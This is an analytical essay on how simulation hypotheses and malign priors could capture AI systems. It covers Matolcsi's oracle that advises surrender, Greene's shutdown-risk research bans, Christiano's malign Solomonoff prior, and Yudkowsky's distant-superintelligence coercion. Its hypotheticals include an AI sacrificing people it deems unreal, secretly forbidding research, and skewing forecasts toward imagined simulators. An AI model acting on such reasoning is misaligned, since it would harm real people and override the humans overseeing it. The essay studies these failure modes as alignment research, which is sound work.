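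In the first case the gain is more than 11,000 times the loss, so the AI would still make the sacrifice if $q-u$ were only one in ten billion, or if it thought there was only one chance in 10,000 that it was simulated. The disputes about SSA, SIA and bland indifference can lower $s$ from 98% to 50%, or perhaps to 5%, but that would not change the AI's decision. To block the argument through $s$ alone, someone would have to persuade the AI that it is almost certainly in base reality.

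The other two changes do block it. If $q$ equals $u$, the size of the reward makes no difference. A cap on $B$ works if it is below about 9 quadrillion lives, but an AI with the table's trillion-life cap would still sacrifice any group of fewer than 900,000 people.

Nobody has any evidence that $q-u$ is one in a million. It could be far smaller. It could also be negative, and then the AI would go to great lengths to protect people. But when the possible reward is this large, a well-meaning AI's treatment of everyone alive can depend on $q-u$, which nobody knows how to estimate.

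### People the AI may not believe in

The factor $1-s$ in the second condition reduces the weight the AI gives to human losses, because the people harmed may not be real. If the AI is 90% confident that it is in a simulation, it gives the loss a tenth of its full weight. If it thinks it has a thousand simulated counterparts for every real one, it gives 8 billion lives the weight of about 8 million.

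Matolcsi illustrates the problem in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* with a story about an AI that advises humanity to surrender territory to hostile aliens because it thinks simulators would want that. As the aliens enslave a poor farmer's family, the farmer objects that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an AI, so the world is probably real. The AI replies that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it heard.

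The AI suspects that it is in what Tomasik calls a solipsist simulation, in which one mind is computed in detail and everything else, including other people, is simulated only superficially. Such simulations take little computing power, so there could be a great many of them. The farmer's own experience is evidence against this, but the AI has no access to it, and a scripted farmer would make the same plea. The AI and the farmer could both be reasoning well and still disagree about whether the farmer exists.

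Matolcsi also argues that these suspicions should grow stronger when one thinks about them. Simulators curious about how young civilisations view the simulation hypothesis would rerun the moments when somebody considers it, but would have no special interest in a day at the beach. Matolcsi puts the chance of being in a solipsist simulation or game below 50% while at the beach and above 50% while writing about simulations. By this reasoning, an AI has the most reason to doubt that people exist while it is considering whether simulators would like a sacrifice, which is also when it decides what to do with those people.

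Kind simulators would make things worse, because the more decent an AI thinks its simulators are, the more it should suspect that the people around it feel nothing. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes that the humans in a simulation should preferably be actors from outside or "p-zombies", beings that behave like people but have no experiences, so that nobody suffers. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) gives about a 60% chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible, provided that technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. Even in futures where conscious simulated minds outnumber humans, Saad expects most large social simulations to contain no conscious minds.

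However, uncertainty about whether simulated people are conscious is a poor reason for a steep discount. Let $e$ be the chance that the people around the AI are conscious if its world is a simulation. The AI should then count a loss of $(1-s+se)L$. With $s$ at 0.9 and $e$ at one half, that is 55% of $L$, or 4.4 billion lives, compared with 800 million if it were certain that simulated people aren't conscious. An AI rationing vaccine that was unsure whether its patients were real would still have strong reason to treat them carefully. Only an AI confident both that it is simulated and that simulated people feel nothing could ignore them.

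### Guessing what simulators want

The AI also has to judge who its simulators are. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin and three colleagues list humans who are dreaming or telling stories, young superintelligences, superintelligences the size of a galaxy, aliens, God, and simulated beings running simulations of their own. They think a superintelligent AI is the most probable simulator, but that we may not be able to work out which kind. They also describe abandoned simulations, which keep running after their creators have lost interest, so an AI in one would have nobody watching to reward it.

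Saad points out that the simulation argument gives no reason to expect unusually good creators, and that the moral defects of our world are some evidence that its creator is flawed or indifferent. *Our Reality* suggests that the simulator could be a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet other superintelligences in space. It would simulate evolved species like ours to learn what kinds of AI they tend to build, which would help it decide how many resources to devote to weapons. Such a simulator wants observations and has no obvious reason to reward the AI for one choice over another.

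Two AIs that have never observed a simulator could make reasonable guesses about rewards that point in opposite directions. When Matolcsi asks what humans should do if they are simulated, the best answer available is ordinary morality, perhaps with extra kindness towards young AIs, whose descendants might be the simulators. An AI that reasoned this way would think $u$ is larger than $q$ and treat people well. The AI in the farmer's story concludes that human values are unusual among civilisations, so most simulators would rather see someone else in charge, which makes $q$ larger than $u$.

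A simulator could have reasons to reward a sacrifice. Saad's report for the Sentience Institute discusses manipulators who run simulations to make their threats credible or to give other agents a reason to obey. Simulators might also cause a sacrifice without wanting one. For example, if they are testing how fast an AI can build a power station around the sun, the AI that scores best may be one that doesn't slow down for the sake of people on Earth.

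An AI may even have experience of simulators who reward it. Saad describes a safety method in which developers test an AI in simulations within simulations and reward good behaviour after an unpredictable delay. The aim is for the AI to keep behaving well after its release because it can't be sure it has been released. The AI would learn that simulators exist, that they care about its conduct and that their rewards can arrive late. Its developers would want it to conclude that it should keep treating people well, but they would also have given it grounds for premise 3, and they can't control which other simulators it will think of.

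### Rival simulators and the many gods objection

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should wager on God's existence, because they would give up something finite for an infinite reward. Denis Diderot replied that there might be more than one God. A different God could reward the opposite behaviour, and Pascal's reasoning would then support both behaviours. In the same way, for every simulator who would reward the AI for sacrificing people, one can imagine another who would reward it for refusing, so the two offers cancel out.

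Critics often compare the philosopher Preston Greene's argument about simulators to Pascal's wager, and Greene responds in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. Greene thinks the many gods objection gets its force from infinite rewards. If Pascal's God offers an infinite reward, any other God who might exist offers just as much in expectation, however unlikely that God is. With finite rewards, an agent can compare how probable and how large they are, as it would with any other risk. Whether the simulators' offers cancel out then depends on their actual probabilities, and imagining a rival simulator isn't enough to show that they do.

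Rival simulators make it hard to predict which way a captured AI will lean, but it will probably still lean, because exact cancellation is unlikely. In the worked example, $q$ and $u$ would have to agree to within about one part in ten billion to stop the AI from leaning heavily one way or the other. An AI that had thought about simulators for long would be unlikely to end up with two numbers that close. The better hope is that the AI declines to use such precise numbers. If it can honestly say only that $q-u$ lies between plus and minus one in a million, it doesn't know whether the sacrifice has positive or negative expected value, and it could sensibly leave the simulators out of the decision.

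In some cases, the offers would not cancel even roughly. One kind of simulator might be much richer than its rivals and offer more, or it might be much more likely to be running the simulation, as Matolcsi thinks successful humans are. Rival simulators may also share an interest. According to Matolcsi, any possible simulator would gain if we handed power to an AI tasked with working out what possible simulators value and serving those values. Simulators who disagree about everything else could all reward that sacrifice.

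Finally, some actions give simulators a motive to respond that the opposite actions don't. For example, a simulator may switch off a world that uses too much computing power, but few would switch one off for using too little.

### Acting as if the world is real

Another objection is that even if the AI is probably simulated, this should not change what it does. Decisions in base reality may matter so much more than decisions in a simulation that an impartial agent should act as if it were in base reality.

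Matolcsi defends this view. Suppose, for illustration, that a million simulated AIs face the same choice as one real AI. Each simulated AI affects 8 billion people, and then its simulation ends. The real AI's choice decides whether $10^{20}$ people will live good lives across the galaxies. Together the simulated AIs affect $8 \times 10^{15}$ people, while the real one affects 12,500 times as many. An AI that cares about everyone equally should therefore choose whatever is best if it is real, even though the chance that it is real is about one in a million.

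Matolcsi applies the same rule to everyday life. While writing the post, Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance of soon being switched off by simulators, perhaps after a message of thanks appeared in the sky, but would refuse to bet $100 on seeing the message, because money is worthless to someone about to be switched off. Tomasik quotes a similar remark by Michael Vassar that if you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because your actions matter a lot if you are right. A commenter on *are we so good to simulate* reaches a similar view with a different argument, that the AI should choose the policy with the best results across all the worlds where something reasons as it does. The AI would then not need to count simulations or decide which world it is in.

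Tomasik's calculation shows that the real world's advantage doesn't grow without limit as the future gets larger. In simplified form, suppose a mature civilisation supports $N$ years of life in total and spends a fraction $f$ of them on simulations of people like us. Helping people now then helps about $fN$ years of life, because all the simulated copies of the helper do the same. Working on the far future affects $N$ years, multiplied by a discount $D$ for how hard that future is to influence. The far future therefore matters $D/f$ times as much as the present, whatever the size of $N$. If $f$ is one in a billion and $D$ is one in a million, it matters a thousand times as much. Tomasik's own rough estimate favours the far future by several orders of magnitude. An AI about to take charge of the world would have a much larger $D$ than a human activist, so the case for acting as if it were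 real is stronger for the AI.

In the worked example, acting as if the world is real protects the size of humanity's future much better than it protects people alive today. If the sacrifice would also destroy that future, then with $s$ at 0.9, the chance of wiping out $10^{20}$ real future lives adds $10^{19}$ to the expected loss, which is over 100,000 times the expected gain. But an AI with linear values could sacrifice everyone alive today and still fill the galaxies with other happy people, and the loss would then stay at 8 billion.

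The objection also assumes that nothing an AI does in a simulation can have large effects. This is false if simulators reward its choices outside the simulation. In the earlier example, with a million simulated AIs for each real one, the AI has about a one-in-a-million chance of being in the real world, where $10^{20}$ lives are at stake, so the expected value is $10^{14}$ lives. If simulators offer $10^{20}$ lives for the opposite choice, and there is a net chance of one in a million that they would really provide them, their offer is worth almost exactly as much. If they offer a thousand times more lives at the same odds, the AI should do what they want.

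Matolcsi has taken both sides on whether people should act as if they were unsimulated. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* doubts that they should, because most of the expected value might come from simulators who give us a tiny slice of a universe vastly bigger than ours. A note in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* answers that if the outer universe is so big, choosing well is even more important in case we are living in it.

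That answer works only if the AI could be in the outer universe. Suppose the outer universe has room for $10^{30}$ lives and the simulators give away a billionth of it, or $10^{21}$ lives, which is more than the $10^{20}$ at stake in a universe like ours. If an AI in the outer universe could have the same evidence and face the same choice, $10^{30}$ lives would depend on that choice and the simulators' gift would hardly matter. But simulators can prevent this by making the simulated universe look different from their own. Matolcsi suggests building simulations where the reachable universe is much smaller than the real one, so that the AI will suspect there are more resources outside. An AI that sees a small universe knows it isn't in the large one, so the reward is tempting again.

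### Huge rewards at tiny odds

Many people would reject the worked example because it lets a very small probability of a very large reward determine the choice. Pascal's mugging, a well-known puzzle, has the same feature. A stranger asks for $5 and promises to use magical powers to save an astronomical number of lives in return. An agent that maximises expected value seems bound to pay, since the stranger can always promise enough lives to outweigh the agent's doubts.

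Tomasik discusses a remedy from the economist Robin Hanson, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called a leverage penalty. The more people a choice is supposed to affect, the less likely it is that any one person really has that much power over them. Tomasik reaches a similar result by counting copies of the person deciding. A universe big enough for $N$ people to depend on one decision also has room for deceived copies of the decider, who are facing liars, pranks or hallucinations, and the number of these copies is roughly proportional to $N$. The chance that the offer is real is then about $k/N$ for some constant $k$, so its expected value stays near $k$ whatever the stranger promises. Yudkowsky worried that such a penalty could make someone disbelieve in a chance to help enormous numbers of people, however strong the evidence.

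Simulators' limited resources have much the same effect as the penalty, because the larger the reward, the fewer AIs can receive it. This rules out unlimited rewards but allows large ones. If the simulators in the outer universe above shared their $10^{21}$ lives among a million AIs, each would get $10^{15}$. With $s$ at 0.9 and a net chance of one in 100,000, that reward has an expected value of 9 billion lives, slightly more than the number of people on Earth.

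Agents that maximise expected value also differ on what counts as a result of their choices. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers what its action would bring about. Under evidential decision theory, it picks the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Saad imagines a fund that will one day pay for "salvation simulations", in which people like us are safe from catastrophe although their evidence suggests otherwise. Setting up the fund can't change which world we are in, but it makes it more likely that many such simulations exist, and so that we are in one. An AI that followed evidential decision theory could take money from hospitals to pay for these simulations, sacrificing people's interests without expecting a reward from any simulator.

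Premise 5 fails if the AI obeys a firm rule against harming people, because no value of $B$ can then justify the sacrifice. But the rule has to cover people the AI believes are unreal. The AI in the farmer's story could accept a rule against harming anyone who exists and break it without noticing. A rule against harming anyone who appears to be a person would protect the farmer whatever the AI believed about simulations.

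### Forbidding research to keep the world running

The sacrifice could be much smaller than the loss of everyone alive. Greene argues that certain kinds of research might lead simulators to switch our world off, and that people should perhaps avoid such research. Greene notes that a 2002 paper by Bostrom ranked the shutdown of our simulation as the third most probable cause of human extinction. Greene is writing about human scientists, but an AI with authority over research could use the same argument to forbid these kinds of research.

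Greene's first concern, which Harris also raised, is that simulated people could overload the simulators' machines by running their own ancestor simulations. Programmers today usually deal with a runaway program by terminating it. Simulators could instead alter the simulated world so that its computers failed or its people lost interest, but that would ruin it for research into history. To find out what caused the First World War, for example, historians would have to simulate the period many times with small changes and realistic people, so they would have good reason to abandon the runs that went wrong.

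Greene considers a simplified case in which Margaret has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past life. The program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run it and lets the others live out their lives. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is real and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0. If she decides to run it, that is strong evidence that the real Margaret does too, and therefore that she is one of the simulations, so under evidential decision theory she shouldn't run it. Under causal decision theory, she should run it if she thinks the chance that doing so would kill her is below one half. But that chance rises and falls with her confidence that she will run it, so some philosophers think the theory gives her no stable answer.

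The second concern is experiments to test whether we are simulated. In 2012, physicists led by Martin Savage suggested looking for signs of a simulation in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares such tests to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If the physicists find nothing, they will learn very little, because a good simulation would look normal. If they find clear evidence, it could change the course of history so much that the simulators have no further use for us.

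Greene supports both arguments with the principle that running an experiment is irrational unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a giant implosion, only extreme benefits could have justified using it.

Suppose an aligned AI decides which research may go ahead. Epidemiologists want to build very detailed simulations of whole societies, which the AI expects to save 10 million lives. It thinks there is a 50% chance that its world is a simulation and, if so, a 1% chance that the project would cause the simulators to end it. If simulated people count fully, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.5 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or 40 million lives, so the AI forbids the project. It would do so at any shutdown risk above 0.25%. The AI gives up the chance to save 10 million people in order to protect everyone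 now living, without counting any other lives or any cosmic reward.

The ban would make no sense for an AI that thinks simulated people are not conscious, since ending their world would then harm nobody in it. Saad also cites work for and against the view that it is dangerous for people to discover that they are simulated. The risk that the discovery leads to a shutdown may be balanced by the risk of never making it. Simulators who suspect that they are simulated themselves might be especially interested in worlds that make the discovery, and might lose patience with one that never does.

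If Margaret refuses to run the program for reasons that the real Margaret would share, she can infer that nobody ran it and that she is real. Similarly, if careful civilisations all forbid ancestor simulations, as Harris argued, the AI should think that it is probably in base reality. But if it lifted the ban for that reason, it would have to expect other civilisations to do the same, and the danger would return. Greene's model implies both that we are probably not simulated and that we should still refrain from creating ancestor simulations. Under the AI's ban, people would permanently go without the research because of simulators who the AI itself thinks probably don't exist.

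An AI could also come to want the simulation shut down if it expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness. Saad warns against acting quickly on such a conclusion, comparing it to jumping off a slowly leaking ship when somebody may yet repair the leak or find a lifeboat. Saad adds that when many well-meaning agents can each take a drastic step alone, one that overestimates the benefits is likely to act. The same reasoning favors temporarily pausing the epidemiologists' project over permanently banning it, with the AI explaining its worries and leaving the decision to people. Greene regards philosophical discussion of simulations as safe because people in base reality would have it too. But if the AI's worries came from physical evidence that the world is simulated, explaining them would reveal the discovery it feared, so it would have a reason to forbid the research without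 telling anyone why.

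## Capture through an AI's predictions

Simulators could influence an AI that only makes predictions, even though it doesn't want the planets or good lives they might offer for its help. Its forecasts, which people act on, depend on what it believes about its own situation. If it thinks that simulators control what it will see next, it will predict whatever it expects them to show it.

### The oracle's forecast

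In Matolcsi's story, the AI that sided with the aliens against the farmer is a predictor of this kind. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that answers questions with its honest best guess. When neighbouring aliens demand territory, the humans ask it how likely their president is to approve, in ten years, of how they handled the crisis. They ask for one probability assuming they go to war and another assuming they give in.

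In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, the oracle starts with the ordinary evidence, which favours war because the humans would almost certainly win and the demands are burdensome and unjust. But solipsist simulations take so little compute that there might be millions of simulated oracles for each real one facing such a decision, so the oracle concludes that it is probably simulated. It then considers why anyone would simulate it, and one natural motive is to influence real oracles that reason as it does, and through them the civilisations that rely on their advice.

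The oracle expects these simulators to favour the aliens, whose values it thinks are more common than human ones. The simulators control what the oracle sees later, so they can help the aliens by showing it a president who approves if it recommends surrender and disapproves if it recommends war. Expecting this, the oracle forecasts that surrender will win approval, and the humans surrender.

Suppose that in the real world the president has a 90% chance of approving of war and a 10% chance of approving of surrender. If the oracle is 99% sure that it is in one of these simulations, it puts the chance of approval at 0.9% for war and 99.1% for surrender. Nobody has offered it a reward, and it may not want anything except to be accurate. This scenario requires only the first two premises behind the capture of a well-meaning AI, that the AI thinks it may be simulated and that it thinks it can guess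 what the simulators want.

### Probability and expected value

One of Matolcsi's two diagnoses is that the oracle and the humans have different evidence about whether they are simulated, which is why the farmer couldn't change the oracle's estimate. If the humans shared that estimate, the oracle's advice might suit them, since they also want things to go well if they are simulated.

Matolcsi thinks the humans' bigger mistake was asking for a probability when they cared about expected value. Even an oracle that believed the humans were as real as itself could conclude that it and the humans were all being simulated together, because simulating one planet takes few resources compared with influencing the future of a universe. But people who weigh decisions by what is at stake would mostly want to know what happens if their world is real, and in that case the answer is 90% for war and 10% for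 surrender.

A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested designing the oracle to care only about giving accurate answers to its makers in base reality, so that it would disregard how well it did in simulations. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is about AIs trained purely to predict, is pessimistic about a similar idea. A model that took the simulation hypothesis seriously and then set it aside would be more like an agent than a predictor, and the point of using predictors is to avoid training agents.

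Giving the model extra assumptions doesn't help much either, since anything people tell it to assume could also happen in a simulation. Telling it to assume a lucky result from a random number generator may even raise the probability it assigns to being in a simulation, because such results are easy to arrange in one.

Matolcsi has since become more doubtful about probabilities themselves. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), Matolcsi supposes there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a spacefaring civilisation spends a billionth of its resources on simulating minds that believe they live at a turning point in their species' history. Matolcsi argues that even then, the simulated minds would far outweigh the real ones in that position, which use a minute share of the universe's energy. Matolcsi still gives probabilities for rain, assuming the world is not a simulation, but now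 declines to give one for being simulated and asks instead what bet or action depends on it.

### Solomonoff induction

The oracle story simplifies a 2016 argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, about an idealised predictor that uses Solomonoff induction.

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. In Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a sequence of observations, written as zeros and ones. A program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. The probability of seeing a sequence $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it:

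$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The predictor discards every program that has got an observation wrong and lets the rest vote on the next one, in proportion to their weights. After seeing 0101, it gives the next bit a probability of being 0 equal to

$$\frac{M(01010)}{M(01010)+M(01011)}$$

This prior, also called the universal prior, formalizes the idea that simpler explanations are more likely. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out a formal version and the guarantee that makes it attractive, which is that its predictions become accurate with enough data if a computable process generates that data. However, no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever print anything more.

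### Agents inside short programs

The weights depend on a program's length, not its running time. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu 2020) considers four programs that could predict what a person will type next. The first simulates the person and their surroundings, the second the whole Earth, and the third the universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Simulating a universe takes far more computation than simulating one room, but the program may be shorter, because a universe's laws and starting conditions may be easier to write down than the exact state of the room.

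A program that simulates a universe may simulate intelligent life even if nobody intended it to. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Xu guesses that it might take about 16 bytes to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading the output, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. This is very speculative because nobody knows how large such a starting pattern would have to be.

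Suppose the inhabitants of such a universe discover that their physics is simple. They may realise that their universe is a hypothesis in the prior of predictors elsewhere. They work out which parts of their world the program might read as its output, and write accurate predictions there of the data another civilisation's predictor is about to receive. When that civilisation faces an important decision, they instead write whatever will lead it to choose what they want. A malign prior is one that gives substantial weight to hypotheses containing agents like these.

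Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then starts to lie need not be longer than one that stays honest, because nobody has to write the change into it. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the inhabitants decide for themselves when to lie.

The manipulative program could be shorter than the honest one. The honest program has to describe our universe and then pick out one camera on one planet. The manipulators' program only has to describe their universe and specify where to read the output, because the manipulators work out everything else. They can also ignore predictors they don't care about. Xu guesses that they would target only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand. This would give their program an advantage of about 20 to 30 bits from the choice of universe and another 10 from the choice of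 decision.

If the manipulative program is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, and both have predicted everything so far, the odds in its favour are

$$\frac{2^{-\ell_{\text{manipulative}}}}{2^{-\ell_{\text{honest}}}} = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

The predictor is then about 99.9999% confident in whatever the manipulators write next. More data won't change the odds as long as both programs keep predicting it correctly. But if the manipulative program is 20 bits *longer*, the odds are a million to one against it. Both programs are probably very long, and nobody knows how to calculate their lengths to anywhere near that accuracy.

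The steep weighting also means that rival manipulators may not cancel out. A civilisation whose program is 10 bits shorter than its rival's has about a thousand times the weight, so a single civilisation could dominate a given decision. Matolcsi's simulators instead gain influence by running many simulations, but the effect on the forecast is the same. A million simulated oracles for each real one give about the same odds as a program 20 bits shorter.

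Christiano later retold the argument as a story, in the discussion under *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A civilisation much like a future humanity learns that a very small program could generate its physics. It spends a tiny part of its resources, perhaps a billion billion years of effort, on reaching whoever might be running that program as a hypothesis. It sends the same message by arranging matter in star-sized clumps, running experiments at unprecedented energies and building a quadrillion cameras. It never finds out whether any of this worked. Christiano thinks a program reading data out of a universe would be much more likely to pick up such signals than the output of one ordinary camera on Earth.

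A critic in the same discussion objected that the inhabitants can't observe which part of their world the program reads, so however clever they are, they can't guess better than the true odds allow. Christiano replied that they don't need to guess correctly, because they can ignore the places they can't control and write in many of the others at once. This seems a good answer to the claim that intelligence gives them no advantage, but it doesn't show that the advantage is large enough.

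### Why some people doubt the argument

LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of posts about the problem, lists contributions from 2018 to 2025. In one from August 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist asks how the manipulators could know what to write. They can influence an ideal predictor that uses the universal prior, but they live inside a computable program, so they can't calculate that prior or simulate anyone who does. At best they can study civilisations that use some practical substitute. But a practical method has to give answers in a reasonable time, so it will favour fast programs. A program that runs a whole universe before it prints anything useful is extremely slow, so the manipulators can't influence the predictors they are able to study.

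Defenders replied that people often influence processes they can't reproduce. An expert advising a government can guess which signals will win its trust without building a copy of the government. A chess program can play well even if it models its opponent's replies many moves ahead as random. The question for nostalgebraist was whether small errors stay small when each approximate predictor contains agents reasoning about a cruder predictor, and the discussion didn't settle it.

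Another of nostalgebraist's doubts was whether civilisations would have a motive to manipulate. If everyone lives inside some program and wants to know which one, then manipulators suffer from manipulation too. Civilisations that reason alike might all see that they would be better off if nobody did it. Xu had also considered this argument, and noted that it fails if some civilisations never notice the danger and trust the prior.

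In April 2025, Cole Wyeth, who had argued against Christiano, described a partial change of mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth had assumed that reasoning with the universal prior is correct, so if it led to taking simulators seriously, people should take them seriously too, and there would be no attack to worry about. Conversations at a conference convinced Wyeth that the prior is wrong in a particular way, because a Solomonoff predictor doesn't account for the fact that it runs on a computer. It treats its data as if it could come from anywhere, such as the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, and so gives too low a probability to the data coming from a sensor attached to a thinking machine.

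The honest program needs extra bits to account for this. The manipulators' program doesn't need most of those bits, because manipulators are interested only in places where something makes decisions. Wyeth compares this to arguing that because you were more likely to be a rock than a thinking being, a thinking being who cares about you must have made the world. People already know that anything reasoning about the world is part of it, so they have less reason to be impressed by this argument.

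Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, between a real planet and a simulation of it in a universe with the same physics. The program for each consists of the laws of physics, some starting conditions, and directions to the right place. If the two programs are about the same length, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, and a trillion simulations outweigh it. But a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations doesn't get a trillion times the weight it would get from one, because picking out one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which roughly cancels the gain from having so many. The comparison therefore depends on whether the simulations as a group are easier to locate than the real planet.

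Wyeth still doubts the argument, and guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice". For it to work, the manipulators' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and leave it with a lot of computing power. The inhabitants also have to care about events in other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals they can't easily model.

### Yudkowsky's distant superintelligence

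Eliezer Yudkowsky's version doesn't need the universal prior, which no real machine can compute. In Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, the manipulator is a superintelligence in another part of the universe, or in another universe, with no causal contact with us. It runs many copies of our AI, or of AIs that ours can't distinguish from itself. The most probable explanation of our AI's observations is then that it is one of the copies, and the superintelligence decides what is true in their world.

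Yudkowsky expects this to work by default if three conditions hold:

1. The AI reasons about what causes its observations, treating itself as part of the world.
2. It expects distant superintelligences to care what happens in our part of the universe, and to take into account that other minds can predict their choices.
3. Someone can redirect its goals by changing its beliefs about its environment.

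The third condition can hold for an AI with good intentions. Yudkowsky's example is an AI built to do what its programmers really mean. It finds the people responsible for the keystrokes it receives, works out what they want and tries to provide it. If it comes to believe that a distant superintelligence is the most probable source of the keystrokes, it will try to do what the superintelligence wants instead, even though its goal has not changed.

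The second condition explains how a superintelligence that can't reach us could still affect us. The immediate harm comes from our AI's own model of the superintelligence. The superintelligence gains from running the copies only because our AI can predict that it would run them. It would prefer to make our AI expect the copies without actually running them. But if our AI is good enough at telling a bluff from a real plan, the superintelligence has to run them, and this would take very few resources compared with what it would gain by controlling everything our civilisation could ever reach.

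### Can experience correct the belief?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano separates a mild form of the problem from a severe one. In the mild form, the AI makes a few mistakes because it thinks it may be simulated, and its overseers correct them. In the severe form, it is perhaps 99.999% sure it is simulated and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano calls this a failure of learning, because an AI that has expected to find itself in a simulation a hundred times and been wrong each time should learn to stop expecting it.

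A standard result supports this for a Solomonoff predictor. A forecast loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits if the predictor gave probability $p$ to what actually happened. If the honest program starts out 20 bits behind and predicts everything correctly, the predictor can lose only about 20 bits in total from then on. A wrong forecast made with 99.999% confidence loses 16.6 bits, so the predictor can make only one. For it to be that wrong 10,000 times, the honest program would have to start about 166,000 bits behind.

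Yudkowsky asks whether the belief would be an error. The distant superintelligence may really run a million copies, in which case most AIs with the same evidence would be simulated, and our AI would be right to think that it probably is too. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove this one.

A further comment, apparently by Christiano, replies that spreading belief evenly over all observers with the same evidence is itself the failure of learning. It adds that calling the resulting belief true or false takes too much philosophy for granted. Solomonoff induction, for example, gives weight to every way of predicting, including some simple ones that reject the simulation argument.

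The two sides disagree about what a failed prediction shows. Suppose the AI has predicted a hundred times that simulators would intervene, and they never have. If it weighs programs by their record, it should have nearly stopped believing in the simulators. If it counts observers, it may have learned nothing, because the superintelligence can start a million new copies that all remember the same hundred failed predictions. Wei Dai similarly argues, in the exchange that Wyeth quotes, that simulators can end a simulation soon after they intervene and use the same computers to start another from the latest point in real history.

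Wyeth replies that a program has to specify the moment of the intervention. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so a Solomonoff predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But the descriptions get longer very slowly, so the predictor might continue to give weight to the possibility for many years, especially around important decisions.

Even if the AI does learn, the first mistake may be enough to do the damage. A comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, apparently also by Christiano, points out that manipulators can be honest except on important decisions where no feedback is available. The oracle's forecast about the aliens fits this description, because the humans surrender territory on the basis of a single answer and never find out what their president would have thought of a war.

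### Do real predictors have this problem?

All real predictors have limited time and memory. A simple remedy is to penalise slow programs. Under the "speed prior" that Xu discusses, a program loses one bit of weight each time its running time doubles, so one that takes a trillion steps loses about 40 bits. A program whose manipulators must evolve, take over their universe and study other universes before they print anything would lose more. But the penalty may not remove all manipulators. Xu cites AI researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program may search for other programs without checking their speed, and could find manipulators that way.

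A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested limiting the predictor to programs below some length and running time, which makes the predictor computable and keeps a version of the guarantee on total losses. Others objected that a faithful simulation of our universe would also be too slow to qualify, so the predictor would have to use efficient shortcuts, some of which might be agents with goals of their own. Such an agent could predict perfectly for years and then use its few permitted bits of error on one forecast that mattered. One sceptic said they might pay $400 for a post explaining how the guarantee rules this out.

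Vanessa Kosoy, a learning theory researcher, doubts that the problem is limited to Solomonoff induction. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that it threatens any sufficiently powerful AI, including neural networks, that favours simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can work out which civilisations exist across possible universes. Such an AI would only have to reason about what the manipulators would do, not simulate their universe. Christiano apparently thought this mattered little in realistic cases, because an AI whose hypotheses contain agents much smarter than itself is using its computing power poorly, which its developers would want to fix anyway.

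John Wentworth, a second reviewer of Xu's post, pointed out that the guarantee of accuracy rules out lasting manipulation given enough data generated by a computable process. The guarantee fails if the predictor's forecasts affect what happens, as they do when people follow an oracle's advice, or if the world contains other predictors of the same ideal kind. Wentworth expects a better theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about to solve the problem. Kosoy has proposed one such theory, meant to remove the manipulators' huge advantage in simplicity but not the manipulators themselves.

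None of these writers tested a trained model. Matolcsi thinks none of this is likely to matter in the real world for some time, and that there are more ordinary reasons a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats anthropic capture as a major challenge that basic training techniques probably won't solve.

A trained model could have learned to predict what will happen in the world its makers live in, or what it will observe next. Simulators could manipulate only the second kind of prediction. Training for accuracy may not favour one over the other, because both give the same predictions for every example in the training data.

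## Errors from observation selection without any simulator

An AI that never thinks about simulators can still make serious errors when it reasons about which observer it is. An observation selection effect arises when only certain observers could have a given piece of evidence. Two rules for correcting this are SSA and SIA. Under SSA, an agent reasons as if it were a random member of its reference class. Under SIA, it favours worlds with more observers like itself. An agent that strictly follows either rule can become almost certain of something that ordinary evidence makes very unlikely.

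### Adam's deer

*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) imagines Adam and Eve as the only people who have ever lived. They know that if they have a child, they will lose Eden and have billions of descendants. Their method of conceiving never fails. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave.

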